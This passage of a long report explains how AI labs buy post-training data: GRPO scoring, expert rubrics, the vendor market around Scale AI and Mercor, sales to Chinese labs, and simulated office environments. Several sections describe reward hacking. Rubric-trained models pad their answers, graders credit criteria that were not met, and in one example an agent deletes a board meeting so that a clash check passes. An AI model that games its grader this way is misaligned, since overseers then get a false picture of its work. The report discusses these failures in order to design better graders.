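| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages barely changed R1's performance in mathematics but made it a far better assistant. Human data can explain only part of this improvement, since models wrote most of the new material. Where DeepSeek had no reliable automatic score, it used human annotation to create demonstrations and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because longer training against a reward model risked reward hacking.

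DeepSeek could take many of its problems from existing exams, competitions and websites, but a lab that wants problems its newest model can't solve often has to commission them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes people paid to write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. One, a retail expert, tried to stump models by asking for a stock-management dashboard.

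### Why difficulty matters

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

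A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven succeed, each gets about +0.38, and the one failure gets about −2.65.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

A lab can make a useful group more likely by allowing more attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

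1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, 64 attempts give it about a 73 per cent chance of at least one correct answer (1 − 0.98^64). R1's 16 attempts would give about 28 per cent, and eight attempts only 15 per cent, so very hard problems take a lot of computing.

A group of eight attempts has about a 6 per cent chance of containing no failures when the pass rate is 70 per cent, and a 43 per cent chance when it is 90 per cent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing problems that the model never solves with others that it solves 5 or 30 per cent of the time. Practice on the easier problems can help the model learn to solve the hardest ones.

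### How an expert writes a rubric

Labs use rubrics to grade work that no program can check, such as financial analysis or medical advice. People still wrote most of these rubrics in January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, who name Mercor as a large producer.

An expert writing a rubric first separates what an answer must include from what would improve it, then lists the mistakes that matter most. Each criterion has to make sense by itself, because the grader may check it without seeing the others. A criterion about dosage, for example, should name the safe dose, because "Gives a safe dose" leaves the grader to work out what is safe.

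*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 units (milliequivalents), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. GPT-4o wrote the rubric from that answer. Five of the rubric's seven criteria, slightly shortened, are enough to grade this reply: "He needs 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units. Give it all in the first four hours."

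| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 5 | No | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | No | 0 |
| Shows the working that leads to 780, before reducing the dose for safety | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains that the test result calls for cautious treatment | 2 | No | 0 |
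| Total | 19 | | 8 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, here 8 / 19, or about 0.42, even though the reply recommends five times the reference dose. If the other attempts in its group scored lower, training would make this reply more likely. An expert could prevent that by giving the dose criterion a much larger weight or by deducting points for a dangerous dose.

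During training, a grading model answers yes or no to each criterion in the rubric, and a program adds up the points. The simplest case is a verifier, which is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. In a second method, the grading model reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

### What rubrics cost to write

Collections of rubrics have become very large. UniPat's ExpertEval has roughly 70,000 criteria, about 22 for each of its 3,213 cases. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria from 262 doctors, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics. *PRBench* (2025) has 19,356 criteria from 182 experts in law and finance, and a separate group of experts checked a sample of the work.

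Writing rubrics is slow. One legal rubric in *ExpertLongBench* (2025) took more than ten hours. Chen and colleagues describe a project in which people spent over 2,800 hours on about 2,600 criteria, or just over an hour each. At that speed and Mercor's average of $85 an hour, a rubric with 22 criteria would cost about $2,000 in labour. But the lab can then use it to grade every attempt the model makes at the task, whereas a human comparison covers only two answers.

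### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a grader's overall impression. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and had GPT-4o mini grade 16 answers to each question. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
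| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives an overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grader compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Every rubric beat an overall score by a wide margin. The model's rubrics were about as good as the doctors' when it had a reference answer to work from, so a lab might pay an expert for the answer and let a model write the criteria. Even without references, rubrics from the stronger GPT-4o reached 34.2 per cent. In another comparison, removing the labels that weighted criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent.

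These results are somewhat biased towards rubrics, because HealthBench uses rubrics and GPT-4o mini graded both the training and the test. On GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice answers need no such grader, the best rubric method beat the method using overall scores by a smaller margin, 7 per cent in relative terms. Scale AI sells expert data, but it would not obviously benefit from a finding that models can write rubrics.

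Other studies are less favourable to model-written rubrics. Chen and colleagues report that, on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, grading models were on average 27 per cent more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. The models' rubrics concentrated on format and length and missed requirements that the question only implied. In another study, GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench test fell from 55.6 per cent with no rubric to 42.9 per cent with carelessly generated ones.

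### What experts cannot put into words

A lawyer may recognise the better of two memos without being able to list what makes it better. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* tested this with 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers scored answers against rubrics 1,539 times and made 1,530 direct comparisons of the same material. Chen and colleagues then measured how well each method's results correlated with the answers' quality ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rubric scores reached only 0.150, while the comparisons reached 0.908. Thirty tasks in one profession are a small sample, but the same experts used both methods, so differences between groups of lawyers can't explain the gap.

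Rubrics are weakest at separating good answers from excellent ones. Once every attempt meets every criterion, all the scores are equal and GRPO has no differences to learn from. One remedy is to write new criteria during training by comparing the model's latest answers with those of an earlier version. Another is to use rubrics to remove the poor answers and go back to comparing the best ones with each other.

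Experts can also put more into words than they do at first. In the project that took 2,800 hours, 39.4 per cent of the criteria described things that users expect but never ask for. Tacit knowledge therefore limits rubrics less when a lab pays experts to spend time explaining it, although the lawyers' results suggest that some of it cannot be put into words.

### Grading errors

A good rubric still needs a grader that applies it correctly. In the bicarbonate example, the fourth criterion requires showing the working "before" reducing the dose, but the reply never reduces it. A strict grader would withhold those 3 points, lowering the reward from 0.42 to 0.26.

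Vinokur (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, compared a model's grading of patent drafts with a patent attorney's. The model's scores rose steadily as drafts were revised using its feedback, but its agreement with the attorney depended heavily on which quality they were grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the model grading answers during training gave credit for criteria that stronger models judged unmet. A stronger grader reduced these errors but could not correct a rubric that left out something important. Even with the stronger grader, the trained model beat the untrained one on the rubric but lost to it when similar graders compared their answers without the rubric.

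### Learning to satisfy the list

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the same problem in medical consultations. Training raised the model's rubric score, but when two judges from different model families saw no rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The trained model wrote four times as much, which can raise a score when extra items earn points and length carries no penalty.

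The judges were AI models. Earlier model judges have tended to favour longer answers, so a preference for much shorter answers is fairly convincing. The effect did not hold in every field. Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and creative writing, and they disagreed in science, so a lab can't assume that a rubric that works in one field will work in another.

Researchers have proposed fixes at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and corrects them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the list the model trains against keeps changing. To detect reward hacking, it also has a second, stronger model from another family grade the same answers every 20 steps, and checks whether the gap between the two scores is growing. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria as the model's mistakes appear, while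 keeping the original requirements. For programming tasks, a lab can also run the code and withhold the reward if it does not work.

Most of these methods use one model to check another, so they don't show whether people would prefer the results. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports an attempt at Meta to bring graders closer to expert taste. A grader with a standard rubric had scored model-written sections of research papers above the published originals every time. Meta developed rubrics that favoured the experts' writing and used them to train a model, and one of its researchers claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence was 38 judgements, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers.

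## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the risks of a shared supplier, from June 2025

Labs keep their orders for training data secret because an order shows what they plan to improve next. The vendor has to know what the lab is ordering, and it can guess from the deadline when the lab wants the new skill. If the lab accepts only tasks that its current model fails, the vendor also learns what that model can't do. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes repeat orders that fill the gaps in a model. A year of such orders could show an outsider where each version was weak and how quickly the lab was improving it.

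Even a short list of what a company wants from vendors can be useful to its competitors. The Chinese technology company Tencent prepared a request for American vendors that covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

A vendor that works for several rival labs holds this kind of information about all of them. It promises each lab confidentiality, but a competitor may buy a stake in the vendor, thieves may copy its files, or the vendor may sell similar work to someone the lab would rather not help. Each of these worries has caused trouble for at least one large vendor since June 2025.

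Using more vendors spreads the risk of a breach but does little to reduce it. If each vendor independently has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, a lab with one vendor has a 5 per cent chance of exposing all its orders. If the lab divides its orders equally among four vendors, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95^4), but each breach exposes only a quarter of the orders, so the average loss is the same. If the lab's rivals use the same four vendors, each vendor also becomes a more attractive target, because one break-in exposes material on several labs.

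### Meta buys 49 per cent of Scale

In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI in non-voting shares. It paid $14.3 billion, which valued the company at $29 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). That was about twice Scale's valuation a year earlier. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work, and Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, took over at Scale. Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and still chairs Scale's board.

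Meta's non-voting shares limit its formal control of Scale, but customers still had reason to worry because Wang now worked for one of their competitors. He had run Scale for nine years and presumably knew a good deal about what each lab had ordered.

OpenAI and Google said they planned to cut ties with Scale, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation*, presumably because they feared their research could reach Meta. Scale denies sharing confidential information with Meta. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, cites a Reuters report that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because rival labs worried that their strategy and technical details could leak. Buteau concludes that neutrality is now part of what a vendor sells.

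The investment and Wang's two jobs are well established, but it is less clear how completely the customers left. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for Google's plan. 유진 (2026), in *알렉산드르 왕 메타행 이후 계속되는 후폭풍…스케일AI, SW 엔지니어 추가 감원*, adds Microsoft to the list and reports that the three companies reduced their work with Scale or turned away from it. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports only that several clients paused their business, and still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale's frontier data team helps. Those two may have kept some projects with Scale or come back later. None of these accounts gives an example of a customer's information reaching Meta.

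Several rivals, including Mercor and Handshake, grew quickly in the months around the deal. micro1's annual recurring revenue rose from $7 million at the start of 2025 to $50 million by September, and its chief executive, Ali Ansari, told TechCrunch that Microsoft was among its customers. How much of the rivals' growth came from customers leaving Scale is unknown, because labs were buying more expert data anyway and some of the growth came before June. OpenAI also dropped Surge in 2025, so independence from Meta didn't guarantee a vendor more work.

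### Scale's layoffs

Within weeks of the deal, Scale dismissed 200 of its 1,400 full-time employees and ended the contracts of 500 other workers. The company blamed overhiring and changes in the market, and said it was not profitable.

Scale then concentrated on building AI systems for large companies and government agencies, and signed up the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. Faisal puts its full-time staff at about 1,300 in mid-2026, up from about 1,200 after the 2025 layoffs, so Scale must have been hiring again. In August 2026 Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, took the appointment as a sign of the turn towards business customers. Of the four Scale customers that Sina Finance names, Meta is the only AI lab. The others are the accounting firm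 EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense.

On 3 December 2026 Business Insider reported that Scale was cutting jobs in its frontier data team, the part of the company that works most closely with AI labs. Scale confirmed the cuts but did not say how many jobs were affected. The widely repeated figure of "dozens" comes from one unnamed person. A spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said Scale was still investing in this business and was reorganising the team to suit "the evolving needs of our AI lab and enterprise customers".

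That explanation could mean that Scale lost lab customers, that labs changed what they buy, or both. Labs have also been taking more of this work in-house, which would have hurt Scale even without Meta's investment. Forbes estimates that Scale's revenue will exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $870 million in 2024, but growth of about 15 per cent over two years is slow compared with Mercor's.

### The Mercor breach

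Mercor had no big lab as an owner, but it exposed its customers to another risk, data theft. On 30 March 2026 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of the company's data. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the group was said to have taken candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, source code, and other company secrets. The article does not cover how the attackers got in.

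The profiles and interviews were of people who had applied to Mercor or worked for it, and the source code was Mercor's own. The labs were also worried about the tasks and instructions they had commissioned. About a week after the attack, Kannegieter could not tell how much of that material the hackers had, if any.

The hackers reportedly offered the data to any number of buyers for $1 million each, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. If the data contained even a few finished projects, a competitor could get them for a small fraction of what the original customer had paid. The competitor could also study how leading labs specify and check their data, which might be useful for longer than the tasks themselves.

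Within days, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed how Meta develops its models. Other labs that used Scale had a similar worry nine months earlier, when Meta bought its stake in the company.

Lawyers were soon preparing class actions over the contractors' personal data, which included Social Security numbers. The harm to contractors may last longer than the harm to labs, because people usually keep the same Social Security number for life, while a lab can change vendors and its plans go out of date in months.

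Mercor lost Meta's business but still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, as Dina reported. The other labs may have decided that they had lost little, or that Mercor's experts were too useful to give up. It is still unclear whether the stolen files included any lab's training tasks.

Kannegieter recommends that the US government help such vendors with security, as the National Security Agency already does for defence contractors. The labs could also demand more of vendors, such as deleting finished projects after delivery. Thieves would then have less to take, but the vendors would lose material they might have resold.

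### Sales to Chinese labs

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies. According to Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two entrepreneurs in the trade, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore a second-hand estimate from people who sell the product. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers more than training environments, and that nobody has published a separate figure for those.

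Forbes linked four American vendors to Chinese labs. The table also lists the government work that a Chinese news account, Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), attributes to two of them.

| Vendor | Reported business with Chinese labs | US government work |
|---|---|---|
| AfterQuery | At least $50m in recurring revenue | None named |
| Mercor | About 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | A contract in July 2026 |
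| Surge | No figure | Small Army and Air Force contracts |
| Turing | No figure | None named |

Mercor reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, and 2 per cent of that would be $40 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million makes $90 million, less than a fifth of the Forbes estimate. Surge, Turing and others would have to account for the other $410 million. The others include Appen, whose Chinese business Palazzolo describes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. The estimate could be right, but the known sales are far too small to confirm it.

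None of the four vendors answered the New York Post when it asked about the sales in August. In early December, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese customers, said they brought in less than 1 per cent of revenue, and denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that he was replying to criticism from the founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale. The lower percentage doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because Mercor's other business was growing fast. The Information reports that Mercor still hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients through its planned Asian office.

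Mercor's denial leaves a harder problem, because a vendor can keep every file it made for OpenAI confidential and still assign the same lawyers to write similar tasks for Tencent. Even under a confidentiality agreement, those lawyers still know from the earlier work which questions a leading model gets wrong and what a good rubric looks like.

### Washington and Scale respond

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the first prominent official demand. He argues that a vendor should not have government contracts while helping a company that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

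On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report that found American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The Select Committee announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees recommended that Congress examine the sales.

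Scale answered on 5 December with *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), which states that the company does not sell data to Chinese labs or train models for them, and has given up an unspecified amount of revenue as a result. Fenkell wants every vendor that serves the American military to meet the same standard. He mainly argues that training data carries experts' knowledge and reveals the priorities of the labs that ordered it. Some of those labs reportedly stopped trusting Scale for the same reason after Meta bought a stake in it.

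Scale stands to gain from the standard it proposes. It published the statement two days after news of its job cuts, while its staff were meeting senior officials at a defence conference. If the US government made vendors choose between Chinese customers and federal contracts, Scale would lose no existing business, but Mercor and Surge would have to give up one or the other. Fenkell's argument may still be right, but Scale's refusal to sell is weak evidence for it.

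### What American export rules cover

American export controls apply mainly to hardware and some technical information. The Commerce Department restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but has had trouble closing gaps in the restrictions. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the government cancelled a rule that had required licences for sales to Chinese firms' overseas operations, without making clear whether the requirement still applied. Chip orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based, had surged over the previous year. In November the department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing.

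The State Department controls exports of technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Just Security argues that these rules apply to controlled technical information even when an AI model produces it. A vendor might therefore need a licence to sell a Chinese lab worked problems in missile guidance, whether a person or a model wrote them, but it would not need one to sell a contract-review rubric.

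The Justice Department also restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule does not cover other data. A vendor that could break the rule by selling thousands of patients' records could still legally sell thousands of American doctors' diagnoses of invented patients, which might be more useful for training.

A proposed law, the ENFORCE Act, would come closer to covering this trade. According to the American Action Forum, it would let the Commerce Department require licences for exporting AI systems and regulate what Americans do for foreign developers. Labs might have to run security checks before working with a Chinese lab that has military links. Similar controls could apply to a vendor, because much of what it sells is the work of Americans.

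### Would a ban do much good?

Dagher thinks the government could act without a new law. The Justice Department could extend its personal-data rule to "covered AI development services" and list the Chinese developers that could not buy them. These services would include expert-written reasoning and training environments made to a customer's specification. The rule would exempt public datasets, which should help it survive a First Amendment challenge and would also avoid a legal exemption for "informational materials".

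Dagher expects the rule to be fairly easy to enforce, because a data vendor has only a handful of well-known customers to check, compared with a chatbot company's millions of users. Vendors also employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report a forbidden sale and collect 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. Some data would still get through, as some chips do, but he argues that raising China's costs is better than having no rule.

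The gaps in the chip controls suggest enforcement would be harder than that. A Chinese lab could order through a foreign subsidiary or a middleman, and the lawyer writing the rubric might never learn who the real customer was. Appen is Australian, so an American rule would not automatically cover it.

Opponents can also point out that China has its own experts. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms called Siriser and Xpert, which pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) a task, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for experts to do more of this work. A ban would send more business to these platforms and to new Chinese vendors such as UniPat. Triolo warns that technology controls in general are hard to define in fast-moving industries, disrupt supply chains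 on both sides and provoke countermeasures.

Chinese state media also make a political case. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) treats the pressure on vendors as a sign of American insecurity and stresses that one vendor earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue in China. That figure also supports the case for cutting ties, because the vendor would lose little by giving up its Chinese business, although AfterQuery would lose more.

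The sales also give Americans some information. American vendors learned from Tencent's request that the company was interested in cybersecurity and self-improving AI. If Tencent bought the same material in China, Americans would be less likely to hear about it.

The weakest part of the case for a ban is the evidence that American data has made much difference to Chinese models. Dagher's leading example is Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in July 2026. But its developer, Moonshot AI, seldom buys data from outside suppliers, according to 硅星人Pro's account of the Chinese market. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of large-scale training on Claude's answers, a practice that a ban on vendors' sales would not prevent.

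A narrow rule is easier to defend than a general ban. Chinese lawyers and accountants can write most of the ordinary professional tasks that a Chinese lab needs, so banning American versions would mainly change who gets paid. In cybersecurity and self-improving AI, however, the possible harm is greater and fewer people have the expertise. Dagher's proposal would list categories of data, so the government could start with those two. A lab such as Tencent could measure how much the American material helps, but it has little reason to publish the result.

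## Simulated workplaces sold as training environments, 2025 and 2026

A rubric may be enough to train a model to write memos, but office work also involves finding the right email, changing a record and dealing with the consequences. Labs buy training environments to teach these skills. Many of these environments are working copies of office software filled with an imaginary company's data.

### The parts of an environment

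硅星人Pro gives the example of a boss who wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and leaves an assistant to arrange it. The assistant has to work out who the boss wants to see and when before booking anything. To sell this as a task, a vendor has to build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system. The details below are invented.

| Part | In this environment |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 400 emails, a month of calendar entries and a list of flights with seats left |
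| Permitted actions | Read and send mail, change the calendar, book and cancel flights |
| Tools | The commands for those actions, such as one that takes a flight number and returns a confirmation |
| Task | "I want to see someone in Shanghai next week. Please arrange it." |
| Grader | A program that inspects the mailbox, calendar and bookings, plus a short rubric |
| Reset | A script that restores the starting state |

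The company HUD makes tools that can turn almost any software into a training environment. According to Kourabi and Patel, HUD puts the application in a container and adds a server that gives the model a list of the tools it can use. When the model issues a command such as "click" or "type", the server carries it out in the application and returns the result.

Vendors can also combine several applications. A programming task might include a code editor, a browser and a copy of the chat program Slack, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change when the model is halfway through.

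### One attempt, from prompt to score

In the Shanghai task, the model searches the mailbox and finds that a supplier, Zhou Min, has offered to meet on Wednesday at 3 pm or Thursday at 10 am. The calendar shows a board meeting on Wednesday afternoon. The model books a flight for Wednesday evening, emails Zhou to accept the Thursday slot, and enters the meeting in the calendar. Each action changes the software, so the flight now has one fewer seat available and the sent folder contains a new message.

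The environment logs every command and result, which together form the trajectory. The grader then checks the final state against four conditions:

- Zhou has received an email accepting Thursday at 10 am.
- The boss has one ticket, on a flight that arrives before the meeting.
- The calendar shows the meeting at the right time.
- All the other calendar entries are unchanged.

The attempt scores 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A notice that an email was sent is weak evidence of success, because the model might have written to the wrong person or forgotten an attachment. A program can't easily tell whether the trip would suit the boss, so an expert has to write criteria for that.

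The last condition guards against a shortcut. Suppose that in another attempt the model accepts the Wednesday slot and deletes the board meeting. This removes the clash, so a grader that checked only for clashes would pass the attempt, and training would make the model more likely to delete meetings.

The lab runs the same task many times and compares the scores, so every attempt has to start from the same state. If one attempt took the last seat on a flight, the next could fail even if the model made no mistake. Attempts that run at the same time also need separate copies of the data. Kourabi and Patel report that the developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once. According to 硅星人Pro, models often failed tests in 2025 because the underlying system had broken down, but this had become much less common by late 2026.

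### Why recordings are not enough

A vendor could save money by recording a person doing the task and selling the recording. Many vendors still deliver material like this, in which every step is fixed in advance. A lab can use it as a demonstration, but a model can't practise in it. For example, if the person opened the mailbox first and the model tries to open the calendar instead, the recording can't show the calendar.

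Recording every route through a task is impractical. A task with ten steps and three sensible choices at each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes, before counting mistakes. The recordings would have to include mistakes too, because a model that books the wrong flight has to learn to cancel it. Working software avoids this problem because it can produce the result of any permitted action when the model takes it.

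The real applications would respond as well, but 64 attempts would send 64 emails to a real supplier and buy 64 tickets. Some companies also block AI agents. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most of them from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

### What people in the trade told Epoch AI

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more. Their early 2026 account is the best public description of this trade, although it consists mostly of estimates by people who buy or sell environments.

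Labs used these environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one start-up said the company received perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for this as for benchmarks. Labs also saved successful trajectories as examples for later training, which is useful when a good attempt is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Programming remained a large market, and its tasks were becoming more like a programmer's job, with a code editor, a project tracker and a record of earlier changes. Interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expenses or updating customer records, and in longer tasks that involve several applications.

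Besides grading that resists cheating and a suitable pass rate, buyers wanted tasks that draw on the same skills. A model that learns to find a customer's record in one task should be able to use that skill in the next, which is less likely if the vendor's tasks are unrelated.

The hardest part was making more tasks without letting quality fall. Founders could find experts, but struggled to supervise them and check their work. One founder said this was the only thing keeping their firm from earning more.

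### A budget for 1,000 tasks

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several interviewees. In rare cases, a complex programming task can cost $20,000. The simulated software is a separate expense, at about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website. One interviewee mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack.

The lab also pays for the computing used in training. Mechanize, a company that sells programming tasks, estimates this at about $2,400 per task. Mechanize benefits from a high estimate because it makes its own prices look low by comparison. The table uses this estimate and assumes that one copy of the software can support all 1,000 tasks.

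| | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One software copy | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Training compute | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Total | $2,620,000 | $4,700,000 |
| Total with exclusive rights | $3.3m to $3.5m | $11.6m to $13.9m |
| Wasted if 300 tasks are faulty | $780,000 | $1,320,000 |

The purchase alone costs between $220,000 and $2.3 million, which fits the contracts interviewees described, from $300,000 to more than $1 million a quarter. Exclusive rights multiply the purchase price by four or five but leave the computing cost unchanged. Barber and Denain don't specify whether the usual task prices already include exclusivity. If those prices do, the fifth row is too high and a shared purchase would cost less than the table shows.

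If 30 per cent of the tasks are faulty, the lab loses what it paid for those tasks and for the computing used on them, which comes to between $2,600 and $4,400 per faulty task. The lab can still use the software. The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, but audits of coding tasks have sometimes found a higher share.

At these prices, buying cheaper tasks can cost a lab more if more of them are faulty. Suppose one vendor charges $200 a task and 30 per cent are faulty, while another charges $800 and 5 per cent are faulty. Excluding software, each sound task costs the lab ($200 + $2,400) / 0.7, or about $3,710, from the first vendor and ($800 + $2,400) / 0.95, or about $3,370, from the second. The second vendor could charge up to about $1,130 a task before the first became the better buy.

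Every attempt at an impossible task fails, so the lab may notice and stop before it has spent the full $2,400. A grader that accepts bad work, as in the case of the deleted board meeting, is harder to notice because the scores look good, and the lab pays to train bad behavior into the model.

### Specialists and older vendors

By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some hired programmers abroad to copy the look and functions of sites such as DoorDash, while Mechanize focused on programming tasks.

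Fleet, which sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, has grown especially fast. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that Fleet's annualised revenue had risen from $1 million late in the previous year to more than $60 million, and that it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million. Fleet calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so $60 million means it sold about $15 million of environments in three months.

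Most specialists keep their environments private and sell them under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect instead runs an open hub for sharing environments and pays bounties for new ones. Its bounties have covered tasks from textbooks, existing benchmarks and AI research. An open environment costs less to try, but a lab gains no advantage over competitors that can download it too.

The older vendors already had experts who could write tasks and grading rules, but they needed software to run the tasks in. Mercor bought Sepal AI, which made environments and other training data (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026). On 9 July 2026, Mercor took a larger step and announced that it would buy Deeptune. Foody (2026) writes in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years and that Mercor was already a customer.

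Deeptune raised $43 million in March to build what it calls "training gyms", in which agents practise the work of accountants, customer support staff and software engineers (Fortune, 2026). One of the investors was Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which later acquired Deeptune. He told Lazarus (2026) that a possible acquisition had been "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for his investment.

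Dina raises a possible conflict of interest. As head of Mercor, Foody had reason to want a low price, but as a shareholder in Deeptune he would gain from a high one. Mercor did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't judge whether the price was fair. But the purchase makes commercial sense, because Mercor can now sell the software, tasks and grading together and keep the margin it once paid to Deeptune.

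### What the labs planned to spend

Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, according to The Information. The company's later accounts are consistent with spending on that scale but don't confirm it, because the published breakdown does not list environments. At $1 billion a year, Anthropic would have spent $750 million in nine months, about 5 per cent of its $15.7 billion in costs other than computing and infrastructure for January to September 2026.

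An order of $1 billion would be very large for these vendors, at more than 16 times Fleet's annualised revenue. Mercor billed all model developers together about $559 million in the first half of 2026, much of it for experts' time. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion, it must have spread the money across many suppliers or counted work by its own staff.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies in early 2026 and was often a new company's first customer. They suggest that Anthropic wanted enough competing suppliers to push prices down. Anthropic required most of these suppliers to follow technical standards so that their products would be easier to use. Kourabi and Patel think OpenAI used fewer vendors but spent more on data overall.

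OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, and OpenAI could reuse them for later models. OpenAI is forecast to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Website copies are therefore a minor expense for a large lab, and most of a budget as large as Anthropic's would have to go to tasks and more elaborate software.

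### Records of real companies

A simulated workplace needs believable emails, files and mistakes. Vendors can have experts or models invent them, or buy the records of a company that has closed.

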